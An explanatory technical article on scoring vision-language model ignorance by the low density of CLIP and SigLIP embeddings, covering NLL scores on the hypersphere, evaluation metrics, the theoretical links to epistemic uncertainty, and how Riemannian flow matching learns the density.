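# Low-density embeddings as a sign of model ignorance: the negative log-likelihood score and its limits

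## What do "embedding", "density" and "ignorance" mean here?

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. The negative log-likelihood score, or NLL score, measures how improbable an embedding is compared with a large collection of other embeddings from the same encoder. Some researchers treat a high score as a sign of ignorance because the embedding lies where few others do, so the encoder was probably trained on few similar inputs. A user could then set aside the model's answer or pass the input to a person.

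Treating improbable inputs with suspicion is a standard idea. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives the negative logarithm of the density as a basic score for spotting inputs unlike the training data, and warns that densities are hard to estimate. Two recent methods apply the idea to vision-language models, which embed images and texts in one shared space. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues, 2026) introduced REPVLM, and *GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, 2026) extended it to pairs of images and texts. Both methods learn the density by flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into data.

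### Embeddings on a sphere

CLIP, the best-known vision-language model, has one encoder for images and one for text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders so that each image's embedding pointed more in the direction of its own caption's embedding and less in the direction of the other 32,767 captions' embeddings.

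This comparison depends only on direction. CLIP first divides every embedding by its own length, so (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Multiplying two scaled vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Without the scaling, a network could increase the sum just by making its vectors longer.

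Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SigLIP in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023). SigLIP keeps CLIP's scaling but changes the training objective. CLIP's objective weighs each pair against all the others in the batch, whereas SigLIP's treats every combination of an image and a text as a separate yes-or-no problem, with "yes" only for true pairs.

Together, all vectors of length one form a sphere. For embeddings of two numbers, this sphere is a circle, and for three it is the surface of a ball. The CLIP and SigLIP models that Nautiyal and colleagues tested produce embeddings of 1,024 numbers, so their embeddings lie on a higher-dimensional surface called a hypersphere. It has 1,023 dimensions rather than 1,024 because the length is fixed.

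The shared space also lets such a model classify images that it was never trained to classify. For each class, a user writes a short text called a prompt, such as "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog". The text encoder embeds each prompt, and the image encoder embeds the photograph. The model then picks the class whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. If the similarities are 0.29 for the cat and 0.24 for the dog, the answer is "cat". If z is the image embedding and t₁, t₂, … are the prompt embeddings, the answer is the class k with the largest product z · tₖ.

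This procedure is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an earlier image classifier, on the large photo collection ImageNet, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images on which ResNet-50 was trained. But the procedure always chooses the most similar prompt, even when none fits. Given only the two prompts above, it would label a photograph of a tractor as a cat or a dog.

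### Density is not probability

A density is an amount of probability per unit of volume. If a number is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 0.1, the total probability of 1 is spread over a length of 0.1, so the density there is 10. The probability of a draw between 0.02 and 0.03 is the density times the length, 10 × 0.01, or 10%. The probability of drawing exactly 0.025, or any other single value, is zero. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a density can exceed one because probabilities belong to regions, not points.

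A region's probability mass is the total probability inside it, which depends on the region's size as well as its density. A city block has more people per square kilometre than the countryside around it, but the countryside may have more people in total. Similarly, a large enough region of low density can contain most of the probability. This happens easily in spaces with hundreds of dimensions because regions differ enormously in volume.

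The NLL score of an embedding z is minus the natural logarithm of the density p at that point:

NLL(z) = −ln p(z)

The lower the density, the higher the score. The score is measured in nats, and each extra nat means the density is lower by a factor of about 2.72. Ju and colleagues use separate densities for images and text, so an image embedding is compared only with other image embeddings, and a text embedding only with other text embeddings. They fit these densities to a proxy dataset, a collection of images and captions that stands in for the encoder's own training data.

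Since a density can exceed one, an NLL can be negative. The density of 10 in the example above gives −2.30. On the hypersphere, negative values are the rule, as the simplest case shows: a uniform density, which treats every direction alike. Its value is one divided by the sphere's surface area, and the area of the unit sphere in d coordinates is

2π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. In three coordinates the area is about 12.6, the density 0.08 and the NLL +2.53. The area grows up to seven coordinates and then shrinks, and from 19 coordinates on it is below one. In 1,024 coordinates it is about 10⁻⁹⁰⁹. The uniform density is therefore about 10⁹⁰⁹, and its NLL is about −2,093 nats. Spread over the 1,023 dimensions of the surface, that is −2.05 nats per dimension, the figure that Nautiyal and colleagues report.

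They use the uniform density's score as a baseline, because a density that has captured nothing about the data stays at this level. On images held out from training, their learned density for CLIP embeddings averages −4.01 nats per dimension. Real embeddings occupy a small part of the sphere, where a good density is far higher than the uniform one. A score of −2.05 would therefore be very high for a photograph. The minus sign does not change this, because zero has no special meaning on this scale. Scores are comparable only within one learned density, so a raw score from a 512-number encoder cannot be compared with one from a 1,024-number encoder.

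### Ignorance and ambiguity

"Ignorance" here means epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more training data. Nautiyal and colleagues give the example of a sketch of a cat shown to a model that had no sketches in its training data. The model can be unsure even if the drawing is clear, and adding sketches to the training data would help.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself. Their example is a search for an image to match the caption "a pet" in a collection with pictures of several different pets. Each of those pictures is a correct match, so training on more captioned photographs would not remove the uncertainty.

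The output of an encoder like CLIP measures neither kind. The encoder is usually "frozen", meaning its internal numbers no longer change after training, and it returns one fixed vector for each input. The caption "a pet", a caption that fits a single photograph, and the sketch each get one point on the sphere. After scaling, all these vectors have the same length, and none comes with a margin of error.

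Software can convert the similarities to the prompts into class probabilities, and Valdenegro-Toro lists one minus the largest of these as an easy measure of uncertainty. But the probabilities add up to 100% even for the tractor, and they change with the list of prompts. They measure how well the image matches each listed class compared with the others, not whether the training data contained anything like the image.

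Another way to detect ignorance is to train several encoders and see where their outputs disagree. Ju and colleagues dismiss this as taking too much compute for models of this size. A density model takes much less because it needs only the finished embeddings. It also doesn't change the encoder's outputs, and it adds a number that may help a user decide when to trust them.

### How researchers test the score

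Researchers test whether the score helps by checking whether high scores go with wrong answers, and whether they go with inputs from an unfamiliar source. The made-up example below illustrates both tests. A model whose density was fitted to photographs has classified six photographs and four sketches. The scores run from 1 to 10 for simplicity, since all the measures that follow depend only on their order.

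| NLL score | Input | Answer | Share rejected before this input | Accuracy on this input and all those below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | sketch | wrong | 0% | 60% |
| 9 | photograph | wrong | 10% | 67% |
| 8 | sketch | right | 20% | 75% |
| 7 | sketch | wrong | 30% | 71% |
| 6 | photograph | right | 40% | 83% |
| 5 | photograph | wrong | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | sketch | right | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | photograph | right | 70% | 100% |
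| 2 | photograph | right | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | photograph | right | 90% | 100% |

Selective classification rejects the inputs with the highest uncertainty and measures the classifier's accuracy on the rest. The model is right on six of ten inputs when none are rejected. Rejecting the input with score 10 leaves six right answers out of nine, or 67%. Plotting the last column against the share of inputs rejected gives the accuracy-rejection curve. The curve should rise, but here it dips twice, when the correctly classified inputs with scores 8 and 6 are rejected.

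Acc@90 is the accuracy at the point on the curve where 90% of the inputs have been rejected and only the 10% with the lowest scores remain. In the example, one photograph remains, and Acc@90 is 100%. Nautiyal and colleagues use 10,000 images per dataset, so they compute Acc@90 on 1,000 images. Acc@90 means little without the accuracy before any rejection, because a value of 85% is a large gain if the model started at 60% but no gain if it started at 85%.

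The Spearman correlation summarises the whole curve. It compares the ranking of the ten rejected shares with the ranking of the ten accuracies, where equal accuracies share a rank. It is 1 if accuracy rises at every step and −1 if accuracy falls at every step. In the example it is 0.94. When there are no ties, a single pair of neighbouring accuracies in the wrong order lowers it from 1 to 0.988.

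This measure is easier to score well on than it sounds. Ju and colleagues write of a "near-perfect correlation between uncertainty and prediction error", but they correlate the share of inputs rejected with the accuracy on the rest, rather than comparing scores with errors input by input. The correlation also does not reflect the size of the gain. If accuracy rises from 60.0% to 60.9% in nine equal steps, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the uncertainty score is nearly useless. Acc@90 shows how large the gain is.

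The second kind of test uses the source of the inputs, not the answers. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the data treated as familiar. Here the photographs are familiar and the sketches are OOD. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Four sketches and six photographs make 24 pairs, and the sketch has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. A value below 0.5 means the OOD inputs tend to get lower scores than the familiar ones.

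FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95% detection, is closer to what a user would experience. It is the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake when the threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the OOD inputs, so lower is better. With only four sketches, reaching 95% means catching all four, so the threshold has to drop to 4. Three of the six photographs score above 4, so FPR95 is 50%. If catching three sketches were enough, the threshold could stay at 7, and only one photograph would be flagged by mistake.

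A single low-scoring sketch thus accounts for two of the three false alarms. But the model classified that sketch correctly, so its low score helped in selective classification. Because the two tests can give opposite results for the same input, a score that does well on one may do poorly on the other.

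## Why would a low density mean that the model does not know?

The link between density and knowledge is clearest for a model that predicts by averaging nearby training examples. Where training inputs are sparse, the model has few examples to average, so its prediction is unreliable. Nautiyal and colleagues justify their score with this argument, citing *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022). But CLIP does not average nearby examples, so Ju and colleagues give a longer argument that starts from the encoder's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

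### Averaging nearby examples

Suppose a model has to estimate the chance that an input x belongs to some class. It has n training examples, keeps those inside a small window of volume V around x, and reports the share of them that belong to the class. If p(x) is the density of training inputs at x, the window holds about n · p(x) · V examples. The variance of an average is the variance of one item divided by the number of items, so the variance of the estimate is about

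σ²(x) / (n · p(x) · V)

where σ²(x) is the variance of the labels at x. For a yes-no label with chance η of "yes", this is η(1 − η).

With 1,000 training examples, a window of width 0.1 contains about 200 examples where the density is 2 and about two where it is 0.02. If the true chance of an outcome is 50%, the typical error in estimating it from the examples in the window is 3.5 percentage points in the dense region and 35 in the sparse one. The NLL score is higher in the sparse region by ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

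Kotelevskii and colleagues use a smoother version, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which gives closer examples more weight and has no sharp window edge. Its variance has the same form, C · σ²(x) / (n · p(x)), where C depends only on how the weights fall off with distance. They measure epistemic uncertainty as a constant times the square root of this variance, and add a separate term for ambiguity, which is large when both labels are common at x. They apply the method to a trained network's embeddings, with labelled examples as the neighbours. In a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, the network's own largest class probability was low only between the crescents. The network remained very confident far from all the data, a mistake that a density term should correct.

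Taking the logarithm of the variance shows how close this comes to the NLL score:

ln(variance) = −ln p(x) + ln σ²(x) + constant

The NLL score and the estimation error rank inputs in the same order if the label variance σ²(x) is the same everywhere. Nautiyal and colleagues state this assumption and call the argument an analogy. If the variance differs between inputs, the model's estimate can be more reliable for an unusual input with an obvious label than for a common input with a doubtful one. For example, labels that split 50:50 have a variance of 0.25, while labels that split 99:1 have a variance of 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. The model can therefore estimate the 99:1 case equally well at about one twenty-fifth of the density, where the NLL score is 3.2 nats higher.

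### From parameters to density in three links

An encoder has no window around x. Every training example helps to set its parameters, and the same parameters then process every input. Many settings of the parameters would fit the training data about equally well, and each would give x a slightly different embedding. If those embeddings nearly coincide, the training data have settled where x belongs. If they scatter, the data have left the question open. Ju and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as this scatter:

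U(x) = Tr(Cov(z))

Here Cov(z) is the covariance matrix of the embedding z over all plausible parameter settings, weighted by how plausible each is. The trace, Tr, adds up the variances of the numbers in the embedding, which gives the average squared distance from the mean embedding. Computing this trace directly would require exploring the plausible settings of a very large network. Ju and colleagues instead connect U(x) to the density of embeddings through three links, labelled A1 to A3.

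A1 connects the scatter to the encoder's sensitivity to its parameters. Let θ* be the trained parameters and J(x) the parameter Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the embedding changes when each parameter changes slightly. For settings θ close to θ*,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

If Σ is the covariance of the plausible parameters, it follows that

U(x) ≈ Tr(J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ)

This link can be derived from the assumption alone that the embedding responds linearly to small parameter changes. Ju and colleagues then shorten the result to "a large J means high uncertainty", which requires slightly stronger assumptions. If the data have fixed some parameters tightly and others loosely, J can be large for the tightly fixed ones while the uncertainty stays small.

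A2 holds that J tends to be small where training inputs are dense. Training adjusts the parameters until no small change reduces the average loss, the penalty for errors. At that point

∫ (∇ℓ)ᵀ J(x) p(x) dx = 0

where ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss with respect to the embedding. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that this condition concerns an average and does not force J to be small at any particular point. One reason is that the contributions can cancel. If one input pulls a parameter up by 5 and another pulls it down by 5, the sum is zero, but 500 and −500 would do as well. A contribution also vanishes wherever ∇ℓ is zero, however large J is. Where p(x) is zero the contribution vanishes too, so the condition leaves J free there. It could be large, but it could also be small. To complete the link, Ju and colleagues appeal to the smoothness of the encoder, which they say keeps J small for familiar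 inputs in practice. Their experiments test the finished score and do not measure J.

A3 is the assumption that embedding density is proportional to input density, p(z) ∝ p(x). The reasoning is that contrastive training, the kind CLIP uses, gathers similar inputs into tight clusters and pushes rare or unfamiliar ones into sparse regions. Nobody has proved A3 for contrastive encoders, which discard much of the input, and Ju and colleagues list it as an open problem. They also suspect that their method has trouble with SigLIP because A3 fails there.

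The three links connect high embedding density to high input density, high input density to a small J, and a small J to low uncertainty. If all three held, a higher NLL score would always mean a higher U(x). Ju and colleagues call the chain "a motivating proxy argument, not a formal identity".

### A line that is most certain where it has no data

A made-up example shows how the inference from low density to ignorance can fail. Suppose someone fits a straight line, y = a + bx, to 100 points, fifty at x = −1 and fifty at x = +1. Each y-value has independent noise with variance σ². The best line passes through the average y-value of each group.

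At x = +1 the fitted value is therefore the average of the 50 points there, and its variance is σ²/50. At x = 0 the fitted value is halfway between the two group averages, so it is the average of all 100 points and its variance is σ²/100. There are no data at x = 0, so the density is zero and the NLL score is infinite, even though the fitted value has half the variance it has where the data are.

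A1 holds exactly here. Raising a by one unit raises the line by 1 at every x, and raising b by one unit raises it by x, so J(x) is the pair (1, x). The variance of each parameter is σ²/100, with no correlation between them, and the formula gives

U(x) = σ²(1 + x²) / 100

A2 fails because the squared length of J, 1 + x², is 2 at the data and falls to its minimum of 1 at x = 0, in the empty middle. The optimality condition still holds, because the errors above and below the line cancel within each group. The variance does grow outside the range of the data. At x = 3 it is σ²/10, ten times its value at x = 0, although the density is zero at both points.

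Low density therefore implies high uncertainty only if the prediction at x depends mainly on data near x. A model that averages neighbouring points uses only those points, whereas the line's prediction at x = 0 depends equally on all 100 points, none of which is near. A neural encoder is somewhere between the two. Like the line, it uses the same parameters for every input, but it has so many that it can fit one region without determining its output in another. We can't tell from theory alone how much a given encoder relies on nearby data.

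### Does embedding density follow input density?

A3 has some independent support. Betser, Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions*, looked for a quick way to estimate how likely an image or caption is. They subtract the average CLIP embedding and then apply a linear transformation called whitening, after which every number in the vector has variance 1 and no two are correlated. If the whitened vectors y follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, the log-density depends only on their length:

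ln p(y) = −½ (d ln 2π + ‖y‖²)

A longer vector means a less likely input. Images with added noise had much longer vectors than clean ones from ImageNet. Among artistic versions of ImageNet objects, graffiti was closest to ordinary photographs and video-game graphics were furthest away. Replacing "woman" with "bride" or "Jenny" made a caption less likely, as expected. These results fit A3, but Betser and colleagues could not check the likelihood values directly because nobody knows the true density of photographs.

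In the same study, the vectors for ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, had almost the same lengths as those for ordinary ImageNet photographs. So even if embedding density reflects how common a kind of image is, it can miss images that are hard for other reasons.

The normal distribution fits only in part. Betser and colleagues tested 5,000 images and their captions from the MS-COCO collection, one coordinate at a time, and 98.3% of the image coordinates and 90.1% of the text coordinates passed the Anderson–Darling test, a standard check for normality. But coordinates that are each normal and uncorrelated need not be jointly normal, and the vectors' lengths suggest that these are not. In 768 dimensions, standard normal vectors have an average length of 27.7 and a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The image vectors average 27.4 with a standard deviation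 of 3.9. (Betser and colleagues give 3.96 as the theoretical value, but that figure comes from using the measured average in the formula instead of the theoretical one.) The misfit helps the score, because if the vectors were exactly normal, nearly all of them would have lengths within about 2 of the average, and length would provide little information about the input.

In *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (2026), Betser, Gofer and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the embeddings are nearly normal. They derive that training with InfoNCE, the type of contrastive objective CLIP uses, produces normal embeddings in the limit. They also observe nearly normal features in synthetic data, in the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 and in large pretrained models. Normality makes densities easy to calculate, but it does not show that the dense parts of the embedding space hold the common inputs,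 as A3 requires.

Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, measure how typical an embedding is by its average cosine similarity to the others, which they call conformity. They also find that frequent concepts bring more uncertainty, because they produce more false negatives in training. In a large batch with many dogs, the objective pushes one dog's photograph away from other dogs' captions that also describe it well. Being common in the training data therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit, though the drawback is closer to ambiguity than to ignorance.

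### A density hidden in the encoder

Another line of work finds the density of inputs in the encoder without using the density of embeddings. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is an encoder trained to make the embeddings of altered versions of an image predict one another, while keeping the embeddings of different images spread out. In *Gaussian Embeddings*, Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) count CLIP as a JEPA. They prove that an encoder whose embeddings follow a standard normal distribution must have learned the density of its training inputs. The proof starts from the fact that a standard normal distribution in many dimensions, suitably scaled, is almost the same as a uniform distribution on a sphere.

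Suppose an encoder takes one-dimensional inputs between 0 and 1, and 90% of them lie below 0.1. To spread its outputs evenly between 0 and 1, the encoder has to stretch the first tenth of the input range over 90% of the output range, which takes a slope of 9. It has to squeeze the rest of the input range into the remaining 10%, with a slope of 0.11. In each region the slope equals the input density, so the density can be read from the slope.

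With images, the input Jacobian takes the place of the slope. It describes how the embedding changes when the pixels change, and its singular values σₖ are the stretching factors in different directions. Balestriero and colleagues define

JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σₖ ln σₖ

so that a high value means a common input. This is not the Jacobian of A1, which describes how the embedding changes when the parameters change. The two should even behave in opposite ways, since A2 expects the parameter Jacobian to be small where data are dense, while the theorem makes the input Jacobian large there.

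On synthetic data with a known density, the correlation between JEPA-SCORE and the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the number of dimensions and samples. On real images the evidence is mostly visual. Four pretrained models, including the CLIP-type model MetaCLIP, ranked similar images as the most and least likely of a class. Pictures of galaxies, which are rare in ordinary image collections, scored far below ImageNet photographs. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, looked at the 25 lowest-scoring images in CIFAR-10 and found that 60% were birds and 24% planes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. They suggest that such images were scarce in the encoder's training data. The exact score takes a lot of computation because the Jacobian of a large encoder is enormous, so Park and Um approximate it with about ten singular values. *LeCellModel* (2026)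 applies JEPA-SCORE to gene activity in single cells.

These results support the view that encoders carry information about how common an input is. They are awkward for A3, however. For an encoder that never gives two inputs the same embedding, the densities obey

ln p(z) = ln p(x) − Σₖ ln σₖ

A3 treats the last term as constant, which means that the encoder stretches every region equally. JEPA-SCORE treats p(z) as constant, which means that the encoder stretches dense regions more, until all regions are equally dense. Both can be true only if all inputs are equally common. In the one-dimensional example, the encoder has flattened the density, so the NLL score is the same for every input and can't tell them apart, while the slope still holds all the information about input density. Ju and colleagues base A3 partly on the tendency of contrastive training to spread embeddings uniformly, but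 that tendency undermines A3 because it makes the encoder stretch dense regions more.

Real encoders stop well short of this extreme. CLIP's embeddings are far from uniform, as the previous section showed, so the NLL score still differs between inputs. But A3 holds even approximately only if the density of the embeddings follows the density of the inputs, and the amount of stretching varies less than the input density does. If several inputs share an embedding, neither method can recover how common each one is. The theorem of Balestriero and colleagues determines the density only up to a rescaling among such inputs.

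### Comparing several models instead

U(x) is defined by disagreement among plausible encoders, so the more direct approach is to train several models and compare their outputs. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) do this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* for networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These networks start from random noise and move it step by step towards an action, predicting a velocity (a direction and speed) at each step. Römer and colleagues fine-tune two copies of one pretrained network on the same data in different orders, then compare the velocities the two copies predict along the path from noise to action.

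They prove that, for exact velocities u₁ and u₂, the differences add up to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

KL = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds

Here s runs from 0 at the noise to 1 at the finished action, and E is the average over the points the first model passes through. The average divergence between pairs of models is in turn an approximate upper bound on epistemic uncertainty. In the line example, this kind of measurement would give the right variance, since lines fitted to fresh samples would differ less at x = 0 than at the data.

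Römer and colleagues used the disagreement as an alarm for robot failures and compared it with logpZO, which fits a flow-based density to the robot's observations. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Across two simulated benchmarks and a real robot, disagreement reached 72%, 8 points more than the density. It did better mainly because it raised fewer false alarms, with no alarm on 81% of successful runs, against 58% for the density. If both sets of figures average over the same runs, the density caught somewhat more of the failures, about 70% against 63%. On the real robot, the unfamiliar scenes had extra objects in the background, such as fruit or a pan, which a capable robot can often ignore.

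The better alarm needs more computation. On the real robot, running two models took 1.53 times as long as running one, and the second model also had to be fine-tuned. Using four models raised the balanced accuracy from 73% to 78% but took 2.48 times as long as using one. Replacing the second model with a randomly perturbed copy of the first, and making fewer comparisons, cut the time to 1.17 times that of one model, with an accuracy of 68%. Ju and colleagues' density score adds about 6% to the computation needed to embed an input.

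Disagreement can also miss ignorance that low density would reveal. Suppose the true relationship in the line example is y = x², which equals 1 at both groups of data and 0 in the middle. Every fitted line then predicts about 1 at x = 0, so the lines agree closely but are all wrong. The zero density at that point would have been a useful warning, because there were no data there to show that a straight line was the wrong model.

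## How does flow matching turn embeddings into a score?

Nobody has a formula for the density of CLIP's embeddings, so using low density as a warning requires estimating it from a sample, such as the embeddings of half a million photographs. One option is to assume a simple shape, as Betser and colleagues did when they treated whitened embeddings as normally distributed. Flow matching instead trains a network to move random noise until it has the same distribution as the data, without assuming that distribution's shape in advance. The density at a point can then be calculated from the noise density where the path to that point began and how much the movement squeezed or spread out the noise along the way.

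### Moving noise to data

A flow can be pictured as many particles that start at time 0, scattered according to a standard normal distribution, and stop at time 1. A velocity field v(x, t) gives the speed and direction of a particle at position x and time t. With the right field, the particles end up distributed like the data. Their motion obeys the ordinary differential equation (ODE) dx/dt = v(x, t), which a computer solves by moving the particles in many small steps.

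Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, proposed a simple way to train a network to represent v. Draw a noise point x₀, a data point x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1, all at random. Then go a fraction t of the way along the straight line between the two points:

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

A particle that travels this line at constant speed has velocity x₁ − x₀. The network receives x_t and t and predicts a velocity. The loss is the average squared distance between the prediction and the true velocity:

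loss = E‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

(Lipman and colleagues also keep a tiny amount of noise around each data point, which these formulas leave out.)

Many lines pass through the same place, and the network isn't told which line a point came from. Suppose one line runs from −1 to +1 and another from +1 to −1. At t = 0.5 both pass through 0, with velocities +2 and −2. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average velocity, which is 0 if the two lines are equally likely. A particle that follows the trained field therefore doesn't usually follow any single training line. Lipman and colleagues proved that the averaged velocities still produce the same overall distribution of particles at every moment as the separate lines do, and at time 1 this is the distribution of the data.

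### What flow matching replaced

The idea of moving noise to data is older than flow matching. The first normalizing flows passed noise through a fixed chain of reversible functions, each with a change in volume that had to be easy to calculate. In 2018, continuous normalizing flows replaced the chain with a velocity field. Training adjusted the field to maximize the density at the data points. Each update required following data points back to the noise, calculating their densities, and working out how every parameter had affected the whole path.

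*Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space* (2025) attributes this procedure's heavy computation to measuring how much the field spreads or squeezes the points and to tracking gradients along the path. *Wavefunction Flows* (2025) calls the procedure "impractically slow" because it requires solving the ODE again for every candidate field. The steps along a path also have to run one after another, even on parallel hardware.

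For each training example, flow matching evaluates the network once, at one point on one line, then compares the result with a known velocity and updates the parameters. Researchers call this "simulation-free" training because it never solves the ODE. When Lipman and colleagues generated small images with their trained models, the ODE solver evaluated the network between 122 and 142 times per image on average. A training method that had to follow such paths would need over a hundred evaluations per example instead of one.

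The cheaper training did not make the densities worse. On CIFAR-10, Lipman and colleagues compared flow matching with three ways of training diffusion models, a related method that learns to remove noise gradually. With the same network architecture, flow matching reached an NLL of 2.99 bits per dimension, against 3.09 for the best of the three. (One bit is 0.69 nats.)

These savings apply only to training. Calculating the density at a particular point still requires solving the ODE and measuring the squeezing along the way.

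### From movement to density

If a small cloud of particles on a line shrinks to a tenth of its length, the density inside it becomes ten times as high. The divergence of the velocity field measures how fast such changes happen. It is positive where the field spreads points apart and negative where it gathers them. In one dimension it is the slope of v with respect to x, and in several dimensions it is a sum of slopes, one for each coordinate.

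Following one particle from x₀ to x₁ and adding up the divergence along its path gives the change-of-variables formula:

ln p₁(x₁) = ln p₀(x₀) − ∫₀¹ div v(x_t, t) dt

Here p₀ is the density of the noise, p₁ is the density at the end of the flow, and x_t is the particle's position at time t. Running the flow backwards from a given x₁ to time 0 gives both the starting point x₀ and the integral, which are needed to find the density at x₁.

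A one-dimensional example can be worked out exactly. Let the noise be standard normal, and let the data be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. A point on a line between a random noise point and a random data point is then also normal, with a standard deviation σ_t given by

σ_t² = (1 − t)² + 0.01 t²

This is 1 at the start and 0.1 at the end. The average velocity of the lines through x at time t is

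v(x, t) = (σ_t′ / σ_t) x

where σ_t′ is the rate at which σ_t changes. Lipman and colleagues derive the same form for any normal distribution that is centred on zero and changes its width over time. At t = 0.5 the factor σ_t′/σ_t is −1.96, so a particle at 0.5 moves towards zero at a speed of 0.98.

The slope of v is σ_t′/σ_t for every x. Its integral over time is ln σ₁ − ln σ₀ = ln 0.1 = −2.303. The flow shrinks all distances from zero by a factor of ten, so a particle that ends at 0.5 started at 5. The formula then gives the following scores:

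| | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point x₀ | 0 | 5 |
| ln p₀(x₀) | −0.919 | −13.419 |
| Minus the divergence integral | +2.303 | +2.303 |
| ln p₁(x₁) | 1.384 | −11.116 |
| NLL score | −1.38 | 11.12 |

The usual formula for a normal density gives the same values. The point at 0.5 is five standard deviations from the mean, and its density is about 1/270,000 of the density at the mean. In this example the flow squeezes every region equally, so the difference between the two scores comes entirely from the starting points.

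### Keeping the path on the sphere

Straight lines work less well for embeddings of length one, because a line between two points on a sphere cuts through the inside. For example, the midpoint between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. In many dimensions, almost every line from random noise to an embedding dips about this far, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given vector (in 512 dimensions, the angle is usually within five degrees of 90). *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (Deschenaux and Gulcehre, 2026) uses this fact in its analysis of a text generator.

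Chen and Lipman (2023), in *Flow Matching on General Geometries*, extended flow matching to curved spaces by replacing the straight line with the shortest path along the surface. On a sphere this is an arc of a great circle, like the route of a long-distance flight. If θ is the angle between the noise point z₀ and the data point z₁, the position at time t is

z_t = [sin((1 − t)θ) z₀ + sin(tθ) z₁] / sin θ

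and the velocity is

u_t = θ [cos(tθ) z₁ − cos((1 − t)θ) z₀] / sin θ

For the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), θ is 1.571 radians. The midpoint of the arc is (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. The velocity there is (−1.11, 1.11), which has length 1.571 because the particle covers the whole arc in one unit of time. This velocity is at right angles to the position. The vectors at right angles to a point z form the tangent space at z, which contains the directions a particle can move in without leaving the surface. The formulas fail only when the two points are exactly opposite, and random noise has zero probability of landing exactly opposite the other point.

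Flows on curved spaces were originally trained with ODE simulations that took a lot of computation, according to *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024). Chen and Lipman's version needs no simulation to train on a sphere. They tested it on an ordinary sphere with maps of volcanic eruptions, earthquakes, floods and fires. It gave better densities than all the earlier methods for eruptions and fires, but not for earthquakes and floods. They also tested it on high-dimensional tori, which combine many circles, and its performance held steady as the number of dimensions grew.

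The averaging argument still works on a sphere because all velocities at one point lie in the same tangent space. Averaging endpoints instead of velocities can fail badly. *Compatible Likelihoods for Flow Matching on Manifolds* (Ng, Batzolis and Girolami, 2026) gives an example on a circle, where noise starts at −36° and +36° and the data lie at −108° and +108°. The path from −36° to +108° and the path from +36° to −108° meet at 0° after a quarter of the time. Their velocities there are equal and opposite, so the correct average velocity is zero.

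A competing method trains the network to predict the endpoint with the smallest average squared distance to the possible data points. That endpoint is 180°, which is 72° from each data point, whereas 0° is 108° from each. The method would therefore send a particle at 0° toward 180°, at 240° per unit of time. Ng and colleagues prove that Chen and Lipman's loss doesn't have this problem, because its ideal solution is the true average velocity. However, they find that the loss, read as a probability model, has a different weakness, which is that it allows velocities too high to lead to any point on the sphere. A reweighted loss that rules these out gave much better densities on two of the four map datasets.

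### Training REPVLM

Ju and colleagues apply Chen and Lipman's method to the embeddings of a frozen vision-language model. Their main experiments use a version of CLIP with embeddings of 512 numbers. For each example in a batch, one training step works as follows:

1. Take an image-text pair from the proxy dataset and choose the image or the text with equal probability. The chosen embedding is z₁, and a label c records whether it is an image or a text.
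2. Draw 512 independent standard normal numbers and divide the resulting vector by its length. This gives a noise point z₀ that is equally likely to lie anywhere on the sphere.
3. Draw a time t between 0 and 1, and calculate the position z_t and the target velocity u_t from the great-circle formulas.
4. Give z_t, t and c to the network, which returns a raw velocity w. Project w onto the tangent space by subtracting the part that points into or out of the sphere: v = w − (w · z_t) z_t.
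5. Calculate the loss ‖v − u_t‖² and adjust the network's parameters to reduce it.

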